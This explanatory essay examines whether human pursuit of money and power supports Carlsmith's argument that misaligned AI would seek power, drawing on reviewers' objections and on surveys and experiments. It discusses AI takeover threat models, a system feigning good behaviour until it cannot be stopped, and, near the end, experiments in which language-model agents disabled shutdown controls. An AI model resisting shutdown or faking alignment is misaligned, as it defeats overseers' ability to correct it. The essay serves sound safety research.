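# Human pursuit of money and power as evidence in Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

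## What the report argues and where humans come in

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a philosophical report on whether humanity could permanently lose control of its future to artificial intelligence. Its central concern is AI systems that act on goals their designers did not intend. Carlsmith argues that such a system would usually have reason to acquire money, computing resources and influence, and to stop people from switching it off, because these things help with almost any goal. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals (what they want for its own sake) tend to share instrumental goals (what they want because it helps with something else). Humans look like the obvious test case. People want very different things out of life, and most of them want money. But most also make no serious attempt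 to become powerful, and it is not clear which fact should count for more when reasoning about AI.

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI, as part of a project called "Worldview Investigations". He released a public draft in April 2021. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the views as unstable and as his own rather than Open Philanthropy's. He added a note with a higher risk estimate in May 2022 and put the report on the preprint server arXiv that June. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (March 2023), he announced an edition less than half as long. Oxford University Press published that edition as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), a volume on the view that improving the far future is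 a key moral priority today.

Open Philanthropy also solicited reviews of the draft and published a dozen of them, some with Carlsmith's replies. One reviewer, David Thorstad, co-edited the Oxford volume and is a critic of the argument. In 2023 the organisation paid for a further round of reviews from 21 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Carlsmith told a Harvard audience in March 2022 that some people put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 70 or 80% while others put it very low, and that this disagreement disturbed him. The transcript of that talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, is the other main source for his views on what human behaviour shows.

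### The six premises

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gives each one a credence (a subjective probability), assuming all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the credences gives his probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Credence, April 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the relevant kind of AI system becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
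| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact (a trillion dollars of damage or more) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power | 40% | 5.4% |
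| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the report's headline figure of about 5%. By the time of the Harvard talk, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%, mainly because he had become more worried about premises two to five, and the note of May 2022 put the new figure in writing. He had not settled on a new number for each premise. He also told the audience that in some moods his estimate rose to 40% or more, and that the format might bias the result downward, because someone unwilling to be confident about any single step will get a small product if there are enough steps. The percentages are best read as a record of where Carlsmith thought the argument was weak.

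Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that instrumental convergence matters most for the third and fourth premises. If power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal for an AI system that gives it no reason to want power (premise three), and systems with the wrong goals can be expected to seek it (premise four). Evidence from human behaviour therefore bears on the probability of catastrophe mainly through these two premises.

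### The systems Carlsmith has in mind

The argument applies to systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted being switched off. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the board, so it is not an APS system.

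Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. Such a system is like an employee who cleverly steals from the company, not one who tries to do the job and gives a bad presentation. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour in which the system tries to gain or keep power. Suppose a system that runs an electricity grid should supply two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one during certain storms. This is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it is not power-seeking unless the system also does something like hack into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resist attempts to take it off the grid.

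A system is "fully PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it does not do so on the inputs it actually receives. Only practical PS-alignment ultimately matters for safety, but if a system is fully PS-aligned, nobody has to predict or control its inputs to keep it safe.

### Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence

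Carlsmith's thesis concerns APS systems that are less than fully aligned. If part of such a system's misaligned behaviour consists of making plans, with strategic awareness, to achieve "problematic objectives", then we should expect, "in general and by default", that the system is also less than fully PS-aligned.

Carlsmith's claim is more cautious than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known formulation, which Thorstad quotes. Bostrom's concerns what many intelligent agents are likely to pursue across a wide range of goals and situations, while Carlsmith's covers only systems that are already planning towards the wrong things. Its conclusion is also modest, because a system is less than fully PS-aligned if it would seek power in an unintended way on even one physically possible input. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith gave a stronger version, on which misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly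 suggests misaligned power-seeking on those same inputs. Applied to people, the written version is compatible with someone who wants many things but never grasps for power in ordinary life, as long as that person would do so in some situation. Such a person is harder to reconcile with the spoken version.

Carlsmith defines power as anything that, in a particular environment, would help many different agents achieve many different goals, so it is useful "almost by definition". More power generally means more options, which makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent prefers. An agent with a problematic objective therefore has an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. Planning and strategic awareness enable it to notice that incentive and act on it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the same thesis, quotes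 Carlsmith's passage about usefulness when it sets out the worry, and that passage doesn't mention humans.

Carlsmith calls the thesis an empirical claim and denies that it is true by definition, despite the near-definitional link between power and usefulness. He can imagine an APS version of the grid system that plans carefully to send electricity to one town but never considers plans that involve seizing anything. Training might produce such a system, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can observe. He doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to understand what power could do for it and consistently disregard this knowledge, which strikes him as "a delicate dance". He also says this is one of the parts of the argument where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, because "planning" and "awareness" may be too loose, as applied to real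 systems, to support the prediction.

The report's claim about power-seeking is empirical, but in 2021 there was little evidence from AI to test it. The report's main AI example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek. The agents learned to grab and lock movable blocks and ramps, though they received rewards only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith admits that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. Humans were the only strategically aware planners that anyone could observe at length.

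### What humans do in the report

Human behaviour could be used to argue for a thesis like this in several ways, which need very different amounts of evidence. One ambitious politician is enough to prove that a planning agent *can* seek power as a means to something else. Supporting a general law about agents would require showing that people with very different aims converge on the same means, and that they do so because the means are useful, not just because they share a biology or a culture. Answering a critic who points to all the people who do not seek power takes much less evidence, because the defender has to show only that the thesis allows for them.

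Carlsmith first uses humans to show that powerful planning agents can exist. He illustrates agentic planning with a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then makes it. In the talk he shows pictures of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider, a mine and a man on the Moon as evidence of how far intelligent agents can reshape the world on purpose. He also observes that humans came to dominate chimpanzees without any single human taking over, to argue that many AI systems could displace humanity without one of them being in charge. These examples don't show how often agents with ordinary goals seek power.

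After giving the usefulness argument, Carlsmith considers two objections based on humans in section 4.2 of the report. The first is that many people plan and understand their situation but are not especially power-seeking. He replies that whether an agent seeks power in practice depends on its capabilities, objectives and circumstances together, and that people who would never devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company would still cross the street for a billion-dollar check. The second objection is that the humans who do seek power got this tendency from evolution, and AI systems will not share that origin.

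Carlsmith concludes from the first exchange that the way people behave when power is easy to get seems "quite compatible with the instrumental convergence thesis". Compatibility is enough for a defence, but it is much weaker than support, because many observations are compatible with a thesis and would be just as likely if it were false. In reply to the evolutionary objection, he goes further and rejects the inference from people to machines, writing in a footnote that his argument "isn't 'humans seek power, therefore AIs will too'". He argues that because power is useful for pursuing objectives, AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it.

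The disclaimer fits with Carlsmith's earlier discussion of whether useful AI systems will need to be planners at all. People have often reasoned that because humans use some ability to do a task, an AI system will need that ability to do it too. His impression is that the track record of such claims "is quite poor", so it would be odd for him to rest the case for power-seeking on the same kind of inference.

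The passage also makes a positive generalisation about people. In the middle of the first reply, Carlsmith asserts that in some circumstances "almost all humans" will try to get and keep some kind of power, especially when they can do so easily. This parallels his thesis about AI, with "some circumstances" corresponding to the "some input" on which a system falls short of PS-alignment. If the claim about humans is true, and if people seek power because it is useful, it is at least a little evidence for the wider law. He supports the claim with the example of the check and an appeal to common knowledge. The 2025 chapter, though heavily cut, keeps the sentence, so the claim remains part of the published case.

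### The answer about money

When an audience member at Harvard asked Carlsmith to say more about the reasons for believing in instrumental convergence, he gave three. First, one can go through particular forms of power, such as technology, energy, survival and intelligence, and ask which objectives each would help with. Second, one can look at people: "Humans like money, and money is a generic form of power." Third, formal results by Alex Turner show that for a large class of objectives, an agent does best by moving to states that leave it more options. Carlsmith added that he goes through "some of the evidence from humans in the report".

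Here the human case is a reason to believe the thesis, alongside a conceptual survey and a set of theorems. It serves as support for a general law, a use that the 2021 footnote seems to decline. The two can be partly reconciled. The footnote rules out a direct inference from human power-seeking to AI power-seeking, but one could reject that inference and still take people's liking for money as a sign of how useful money is to agents in general. However, section 4.2 doesn't contain the body of human evidence the remark suggests. It answers two objections and makes one broad claim about human nature along the way.

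Carlsmith made the point about money in an unscripted reply and hedged it, so relying on it heavily would be a mistake. He asked whether humans' liking for money is an idiosyncrasy or reflects "a structural feature of being an agent" who wants to influence the world, and he did not answer. The example also shows less than the argument needs, because wanting money is very different from wanting control over everyone else. Thorstad bases much of his criticism on that difference. The observation about money supports a law about agents only to the extent that the structural answer is justified, and to justify it Carlsmith has to return to the argument from usefulness.

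## Why many people seek little power

If power helps with almost any goal, people who can plan and who understand what power would do for them should want a lot of it. Many don't seem to. They turn down promotions, never run for office and spend their free evenings watching television. Yet they plan holidays and mortgages, and they know that a senator or a billionaire can get more done than they can. Carlsmith's thesis concerns systems that plan and understand power, as most adults do. So either a planner needs something more before it seeks power, which an AI system might lack, or something is holding people back.

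Carlsmith cites two sources for this objection. One is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski. Its "Argument From My Roommate" describes a roommate who was the smartest person Ceglowski had ever met, but who only lay around, smoked cannabis and played World of Warcraft. Ceglowski infers that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy. He says a superintelligent machine might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. The other source is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". He offers women as a counterexample, describing them as an advanced form of intelligence that "evolved without this defect".

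The thesis is about what happens "in general and by default", which allows for exceptions, so an anecdote and a quip can't refute it. The objection still has force because unambitious people are so common. But the brownie example supports Ceglowski less than it seems to. A machine that manipulates people into fetching brownies is using influence as a means to an end, as the thesis predicts, even if nobody would worry much about it.

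### The company and the check

According to Carlsmith, most people's capabilities, objectives and circumstances all discourage them from seeking power. Their abilities are close to those of their peers, so anyone who tried to seize power would face opponents about as strong as they are. People have limited time, and many routes to power carry legal or social penalties. Many would also violate ethical constraints that people care about for their own sake. Several of these obstacles apply to founding a billion-dollar company, but none apply to crossing the street for a billion-dollar check.

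The contrast comes from comparing expected gain (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it) with cost. The numbers below are invented and based on a salary of $50,000 a year, which the founder gives up for ten years.

| Case (invented numbers) | Chance of $1 billion | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee founds a company | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Exceptionally able founder does the same | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $500,000 |
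| Anyone crosses the street for the check | Nearly certain | About $1 billion | Under $1 (a minute's time) |

The attempt would cost the ordinary employee fifty times the expected gain, and it would break even only if the odds improved to 1 in 2,000. Most people would want better odds than that, because the last hundred million dollars improves a life much less than the first million. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the check was genuine would be worth $1,000 on average, which is a good return on a minute's walk. Even if everyone in the table wanted money equally, the able founder would try and the employee wouldn't, because they differ in capability, the factor Carlsmith expects to change most with advanced AI.

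However, the check removes effort, risk and harm to others together, so it can't show which of them normally restrains people. Different offers would separate them. Lazy people would decline the billion dollars if it came with ten years of drudgery, and cautious people would decline it if it came with an even chance of prison. If it involved no work or danger but came out of strangers' pension savings, only people who minded the harm would refuse. The distinction matters for AI because greater capability reduces effort and risk but doesn't reduce the harm. Whether a very capable system would take the pension money depends on its objectives, and how people respond to the check isn't evidence about those.

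Carlsmith's other human example, a contractor called Bob, mainly concerns risk. Bob and his employer each want money for themselves, so their aims conflict. The arrangement still works because the employer pays for the job, keeps Bob away from the company's bank account, and can rely on legal and social pressures to make theft unattractive. Bob's honesty therefore depends partly on what he could get away with. Carlsmith points out that if Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account unnoticed, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the penalties would deter him less.

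Bob, a contractor Carlsmith invented, illustrates well why security that works on a weak agent may fail on a strong one. But he isn't evidence about people, because he is fictional and has no motive except money. A contractor who finds theft repugnant could learn to hack and still leave the account alone. The example assumes that real contractors resemble Bob, but how many do is an empirical question.

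### The couch potato

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the draft, made the objection more strongly in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He gave the third premise a probability of only 15%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and estimated a 0.4% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

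Garfinkel gives the example of a stereotypical couch potato, who plays video games, runs errands, sometimes sees friends, and considers going to the gym but stays home. This person plans and is strategically aware. Garfinkel doesn't think that a delicate balance of objectives keeps couch potatoes harmless, or that a small change in what they want would make them seek power. He suspects that the word "objectives" is misleading here because it makes building a harmless system sound like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping that their thrusts cancel out.

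Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as snacks, good films and avoiding hassle, and that they will seek power if it takes little enough effort. They will generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, for example. His main answer, though, is that it may be easy to build a planner as harmless as a couch potato, but it is hard to build one that is equally harmless and also much better than humans at science, hacking, strategy and persuasion. He thinks one has to ask what happens when a "superintelligent couch potato" applies extreme ability to those modest wants.

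He then conceded to Garfinkel that people who are very good at science and engineering can be like couch potatoes in many respects, so it "doesn't seem that hard" to imagine raising those abilities without adding much power-seeking. These people resemble Ceglowski's roommate, except that they have careers. If ability reliably brought ambition with it, the ablest people should be conspicuously power-hungry, and many are not. But the human range is narrow. Even a brilliant chemist faces laws, rivals and a shortage of time, and can't take over anything by doing a few jumping jacks. The unambitious chemist is therefore decent evidence that skill at science doesn't make people want power, but weak evidence about what the chemist would do if gaining power took no effort or risk.

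### Ethics as a cost and ethics as a limit

Carlsmith includes ethics among the things that restrain people, and it can do this in two ways. Some people weigh an action's gain against the effort, the risk and the harm to others. For them, a large enough gain can justify the action, however heavily they weigh the harm. Other people rule out unacceptable actions before comparing the rest, no matter how large the gain would be.

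People who weigh ethics against other considerations and people who treat it as a limit would both pick up the check, since that harms nobody, but they differ over the pension money. If ethics is always just one consideration among others, Carlsmith's reply applies to nearly everyone, because a person would give in if the gains were large enough and the risks small enough. If ethics is sometimes a limit, some people would refuse certain kinds of power whatever the gains and risks, and those kinds matter most for an argument about seizing control.

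In his Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel gives a deliberately disgusting example of a limit on what people will do to reach their goals. If people could achieve some cherished goal by disembowelling an acquaintance with their bare hands and teeth, most would think, "Well, I'm not going to do that," without weighing the goal against the deed. Garfinkel finds it fairly easy to imagine training an AI system to react in the same way to killing its user or disabling its own off switch. Such a system could still have faulty goals. He describes one that has learned to rate all violence very badly but, because its training building had only one fire exit, has learned to avoid only that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building, it wrongly walks through fire exits but still hurts nobody.

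Carlsmith accepted much of this. When the fault in a system's objectives is a missing constraint, like the one about fire exits, he found it "a lot less clear" that the fault would give the system a reason to seek power. He said one of his main sources of optimism was the possibility of training in an aversion to bad forms of power-seeking. But he worried that a system with a rule against murder might settle on a close substitute, such as freezing people. He also worried that developers can't train in an aversion to everything that looks like power-seeking, because a useful system needs some forms of power, such as new information.

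In a footnote to the report, Carlsmith treats the objection to murder more like one consideration to be weighed against others. He says people rarely consider killing anyone because it rarely serves their goals, given that they object to it in itself and face other deterrents. He expects people to consider it much more often where it would serve their goals, as perhaps it would for sociopaths in a violent and lawless place. That is plausible, but to find out whether a moral limit holds under pressure, the people to study would be those of ordinary conscience in the same place, not sociopaths.

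### How much money and power people want

Whether almost everyone seeks power when they would give up little to get it is partly a factual question. Some studies come close to addressing this question, although none of the researchers set out to test Carlsmith's claim.

In the largest study, *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". The researchers had people choose among hypothetical lotteries with equal odds so that they wouldn't think about the long hours, risky investments or crime it might take to get rich, Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last, and the top prize would have made the winner the richest person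 in the world at the time.

This is close to Carlsmith's check, except that respondents chose the amount. A larger prize required no more effort and was no harder to win, so anyone who always prefers more money should have chosen $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% did so, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. In a later post, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain writes that under 25% overall chose the top prize.

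The result is evidence against the idea that people want as much power as they can get whenever getting it has no downside. Carlsmith claims only that almost everyone will seek *some* kind of power in *some* circumstances, and the result is much weaker evidence against that, since $10 million is a lot of money to most people. Carlsmith's check is also an all-or-nothing offer, so someone who would choose $10 million from a list might still cross the street for a billion. And the question was hypothetical, so respondents could have imagined drawbacks to the larger prizes, such as unwanted attention or begging relatives, that the design was meant to exclude.

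Bain also reports a reanalysis of an American survey from 1975 to 1991, in which only about half the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The share rose over the period, and Bain links this rise to cuts in public services that left people more dependent on their own resources. If that explanation is right, it fits Carlsmith's point that how much power people seek depends partly on their circumstances.

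Joris Lammers of the University of Cologne and colleagues studied power more directly in nine experiments published in 2016, which distinguished influence over other people from autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. In one experiment, participants imagined a promotion with a grander title and more power but no more pay. Most people would turn it down, according to a New York Magazine article excerpted on the press page of C-SEB, a Cologne research centre. Across the experiments, people wanted power when they saw it as a source of autonomy. The researchers concluded that gaining autonomy "quenches the desire for power", while gaining influence did not.

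The desire for autonomy is reassuring in humans because it is limited and one person can satisfy it without ruling anyone else. It is less reassuring in AI systems. Freedom from interference is a form of power under Carlsmith's definition, and a system that wanted only this freedom would still have a reason to resist being retrained or switched off.

In two other experiments, power could not make its holder any richer. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, gave paired players $12.30 each and let one of them spend up to $2 on the ability to change the other's earnings. The buyer could only lose money by doing so, yet only 24% of subjects bought this power once or never over the rounds, and many of the others bought more of it than they used. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people in six countries and looked for two ways of dividing money between strangers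 that each participant considered equally good. They then measured what the participant would pay to choose between the two instead of letting someone else choose. Of the 1,514 people they could measure, 41.4% would pay to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% would pay to be rid of it. Men and women did not differ, so this result doesn't support Pinker's remark, at least for this kind of power.

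These experiments tested whether people want power as an end, while Carlsmith's thesis is about power as a means. An agent who valued power only for its usefulness would pay nothing to keep the choice that Gomez-Martinez and Herz offered. In the other game, such an agent might still pay in order to help or hurt the other player. Gidseg therefore added a version in which the power changed only worthless points, and many subjects bought just as much of it. The people who paid to give up the choice are still a problem for any simple version of the claim about cheap power, because they found holding power a burden in itself. Those who paid to keep it raise a different problem, because if many humans enjoy power for its own sake, their pursuit of it is weaker evidence that it is useful.

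### What would count against the claim

In his sentence about "almost all humans," Carlsmith doesn't specify which kinds of power count, in which circumstances, or how small the sacrifice has to be. A defender could therefore explain away almost any refusal. The defender could say that someone who turns down a billion dollars on principle would have had to compromise their morals too much, and that for someone who chooses $10 million over $100 billion, the rest of the money would not have served their goals. A claim defended this way is compatible with anything people might do, so it can't support a wider law about agents.

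This explanation can be tested if someone independently establishes people's goals, and what they would have to give up for power, before seeing what they choose. Carlsmith's prediction for AI suggests how to do this. He expects a system to seek power when it is planning towards an objective, power would promote that objective, and the system is in a position to recognise this. A person who met the same conditions, could gain power by giving up almost nothing, and still didn't seek it would be a counterexample, and many such people would be a serious problem for the explanation.

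If people want money as a means, the most altruistic respondents to Bain and Bongiorno's survey should have been especially keen on the top prize, since they could help others far more with $100 billion than with $10 million. But Bain reports that those who chose it ranked helping others no higher among their values than those who chose less, although they were more likely to say they would use the money to help. This is only weak evidence, because the question was about people's own ideal lives, which may have kept them from thinking about charity. A more demanding test would be whether people take power at others' expense when they can do so easily and unseen, which we wouldn't know even if everyone accepted the billion-dollar check.

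## Whether evolution explains human power-seeking instead

Suppose almost everyone would take money or influence if it came cheaply enough. Getting from this fact about people to a prediction about AI takes three premises:

1. People with very different final goals seek money and influence.
2. They do so because money and influence are useful for those goals.
3. The same usefulness would move an AI system that plans and understands what power can do.

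Carlsmith says in his 2021 footnote that he is not making this inference, though his Harvard remark about money comes close to it. His critics mostly dispute the claim that people seek power because it is useful. If people seek it for some other reason, and machines lack that reason, human behaviour is a poor guide to machine behaviour.

### An evolved drive or a learned one

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun offer the best-known rival explanation in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human history. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and so reproduce. But intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, just as having horns does not, and AI systems never went through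 natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun point to Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Pinker's remark about women makes a similar point about people. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, summarizes the optimists' position as the view that evolved aliens might threaten humanity but machines built by humans would not.

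Elephants are decent evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a taste for dominance. But Carlsmith's thesis doesn't depend on AI having one. A machine whose only goal was to finish a calculation would have a reason to keep running, whether or not it minded being switched off. Carlsmith cites Zador and LeCun for the evolutionary objection, and complains that some versions of it never address the argument that power is useful for pursuing other goals.

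The evolved drive is a more serious rival as an explanation of *human* behaviour. It still leaves some role for usefulness, since evolution presumably favoured people who sought control because control brought them food, safety and mates. But that would show only that power helped with one goal, reproduction, not that agents with many different goals converge on power. The evolved drive also casts some doubt on how much people's final goals differ, because a banker, a bishop and a general may all be after status.

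Carlsmith notes that one could also attribute human power-seeking to culture or the economic system, and he reads Ceglowski as doing something like this for one group of people. Ceglowski lists the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects AI systems to share, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and calls them the "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that Silicon Valley's AI believers seem to follow. Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey gives the cultural explanation some support, since the share of people who wanted the largest prize varied almost fivefold between countries. Culture explains that variation better than it explains why people everywhere want at least some money.

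### Garfinkel's argument

Garfinkel makes a stronger objection in his Open Philanthropy review, because it requires only that evolution would have made people seek power even if Carlsmith's thesis were false, not that evolution is the whole explanation. As he recalls the research, high-end estimates of violent death in the past imply that people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about a quarter of a murder each. He also cites David Geary's book *Origin of Mind*, which describes human evolution as mainly a struggle with other people for control of resources. AI developers, by contrast, would almost never reward anything like opportunistic murder, and they might quite often reward a system for giving up power, such as letting a particular person deactivate it. Garfinkel concludes that it would be "strange and confusing" if humans consistently refrained from aggressive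 power-seeking, whether or not Carlsmith's key arguments are correct.

This point is about the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing human power-seeking if the thesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the thesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers below are invented, for someone who starts out giving the thesis a 50% probability.

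| Assumption (invented numbers) | Probability if thesis true | Probability if thesis false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution would make people seek power anyway | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Nothing else would make power-seeking likely | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 76% |

Under Garfinkel's assumption, the human pursuit of money and power is almost worthless as evidence for the thesis, even though the thesis predicts it very well. Carlsmith's word "compatible" concerns only how likely this behavior is if the thesis is true, but the dispute is about how likely it is if the thesis is false.

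The right value for that number depends on the behaviour being explained. Garfinkel's case is strongest for violence and the domination of rivals, which evolution could reward directly. It is weaker for fundraising. Campaigners for and against abortion both raise money, and their need to pay staff explains this more naturally than an evolved love of control does. Selection still plays some part, because campaigns that fail to raise money close down and nobody observes them. But the more ordinary the form of power, the stronger usefulness is as an explanation compared with the alternatives.

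### Whether training could do the opposite

Carlsmith's main argument rests on usefulness, so he could concede all of this without weakening it much. He also replies that some ways of training AI resemble evolution. His examples are large environments in which many agents learn by competing, and the "league" of rival agents that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Elsewhere in his review, Garfinkel raises the related possibility that if some AI systems outcompete others after release, competition could favour certain traits whatever the developers intended.

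Carlsmith thinks the strongest form of the objection is that evolution wasn't directed at producing people who don't seek power, whereas AI developers will be trying to produce systems that don't, and this may not be very hard. Garfinkel illustrates this with a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine makes a huge number of journeys possible, so it is the best first move for nearly any goal concerning the car's path. Yet if people give negative feedback whenever the engine starts, the car will soon learn to leave it off. Giving the car thousands more speeds would make starting the engine even more useful for most goals, but it wouldn't make the training any harder.

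Real systems would have many ways to gain power, and training could cover only some of them, so a system might learn too narrow a lesson, as with the fire exits. Garfinkel accepts this, but he thinks it would take an enormous failure of this kind for a system to conquer the world after training that consistently penalised violence and coercion. He says that planes tend to crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, whereas no sensible way of making pants produces pants that explode. He regards it as an open question which of these failures an AI catastrophe resembles more.

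In his written replies, Carlsmith liked both examples, but said he worried less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that a system produces for bad reasons. A science system that had come to want as much knowledge as possible might realise it would learn more by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Training would then reward its good behaviour and leave the goal in place. He acknowledged that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen. The toy car example can't settle the matter because the car doesn't plan, and Garfinkel has some sympathy for the idea that planning makes a system substantially more dangerous.

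Carlsmith and Garfinkel also disagree about what human restraint shows. In a footnote, Carlsmith discusses why people seldom consider murder, whereas Garfinkel suggests that AI systems might consider such acts and consistently rate them very badly. A system that ignores murder only because it has never been worthwhile may reconsider if murder becomes worthwhile.

Garfinkel finds human history reassuring on this point. Evolution sometimes rewarded violence, but violence also often led to retaliation and ostracism, and even this mixed feedback made many people treat some acts as nearly off-limits. Consistently negative feedback in AI training should produce a firmer refusal. Carlsmith counts such training among his main reasons for optimism, but adds that the aversion would have to survive as the system became more capable.

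Garfinkel's reassurance relies on comparing AI training with evolution, so he can't also hold that the two are too different to compare. His position is consistent if the differences all favour safety, as he thinks they do. Carlsmith also relies on evolution where it supports his case. He points out that selection for passing on genes produced people who use birth control, which suggests that training a system to meet some standard may not make it care about that standard. If AI training is quite unlike evolution, both this warning and the evidence from human ambition are weaker.

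Garfinkel called the third premise, about the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, the most important point of disagreement. Substituting his 15% for Carlsmith's 40% would cut Carlsmith's original estimate of catastrophe from 5.1% to 1.9%. The remaining difference from Garfinkel's 0.4% comes from the other premises, especially the first, which is unrelated to human nature. Garfinkel gives only a 30% chance that the relevant systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 65%.

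### What the desire for money can show

Money could help to separate the explanations, because humans can't have evolved to want it specifically. The psychologists Lea and Webley write in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) that money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for significant genetic adaptation. People from cultures without money also take to it quickly when they move to a culture that uses it. Lea and Webley compare two theories of why people want money. Under what they call Tool Theory, people want it only for what they can exchange it for. Under Drug Theory, money also triggers a response that evolved for something else, as a sweetener does.

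Some of Lea and Webley's evidence supports Tool Theory. When a currency collapses, people rapidly lose interest in it, and in countries with high inflation they stop wanting the local money but still want dollars. Other findings fit the theory less well. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Consumers and investors respond to the number on a price or payment even when inflation has changed what it will buy. Young adults in Britain think it inappropriate to give their mothers cash, although cash would let a mother choose her own present. Misers hoard far more money than they have any use for. Lea and Webley conclude that Tool Theory is correct but incomplete, and they suggest that money also exploits instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

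*Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), one of the commentaries published with their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, objected that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to reveal much about money. Some of the evidence for Drug Theory does seem irrelevant. For instance, the rule against giving one's mother cash shows where people think money is appropriate, but is little evidence of why they want it.

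The collapsing currencies are the most helpful evidence for Carlsmith, because people's desire for the money changed along with its usefulness. This is good evidence that people want money largely as a means, but weaker evidence that they want it for many *different* ends, because someone who wanted money purely for status would also lose interest in worthless banknotes. People could get their ends from an evolved drive and still use ordinary planning to choose the means.

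### Agents that did not evolve

AI systems allow a cleaner test, since researchers can set their goals and vary what is useful. The hide-and-seek experiment that Carlsmith cites was an early example. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, so the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. In another environment, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders began locking every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them. The two teams had opposite goals and no evolutionary past, yet both sought control of the same objects, a small case of convergence that human nature can't explain. But training rewarded whatever won games, and nobody was trying to train this behavior away. Carlsmith notes that the researchers seem to have set the game up to see whether such tool use would emerge.

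Later experiments used language models, which can operate a computer and read its rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions never suggested. In one task, a training run was about to be terminated to control costs, and the agent had to save it. The agent could follow the official procedure and request an extension, or take the shortcut and disable the shutdown controls. The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total.

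The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Changes to the situation had a large effect:

| Change to the task | Effect on shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked, shortcut still forbidden | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |
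| Agent told that success is critical | 0.0 |

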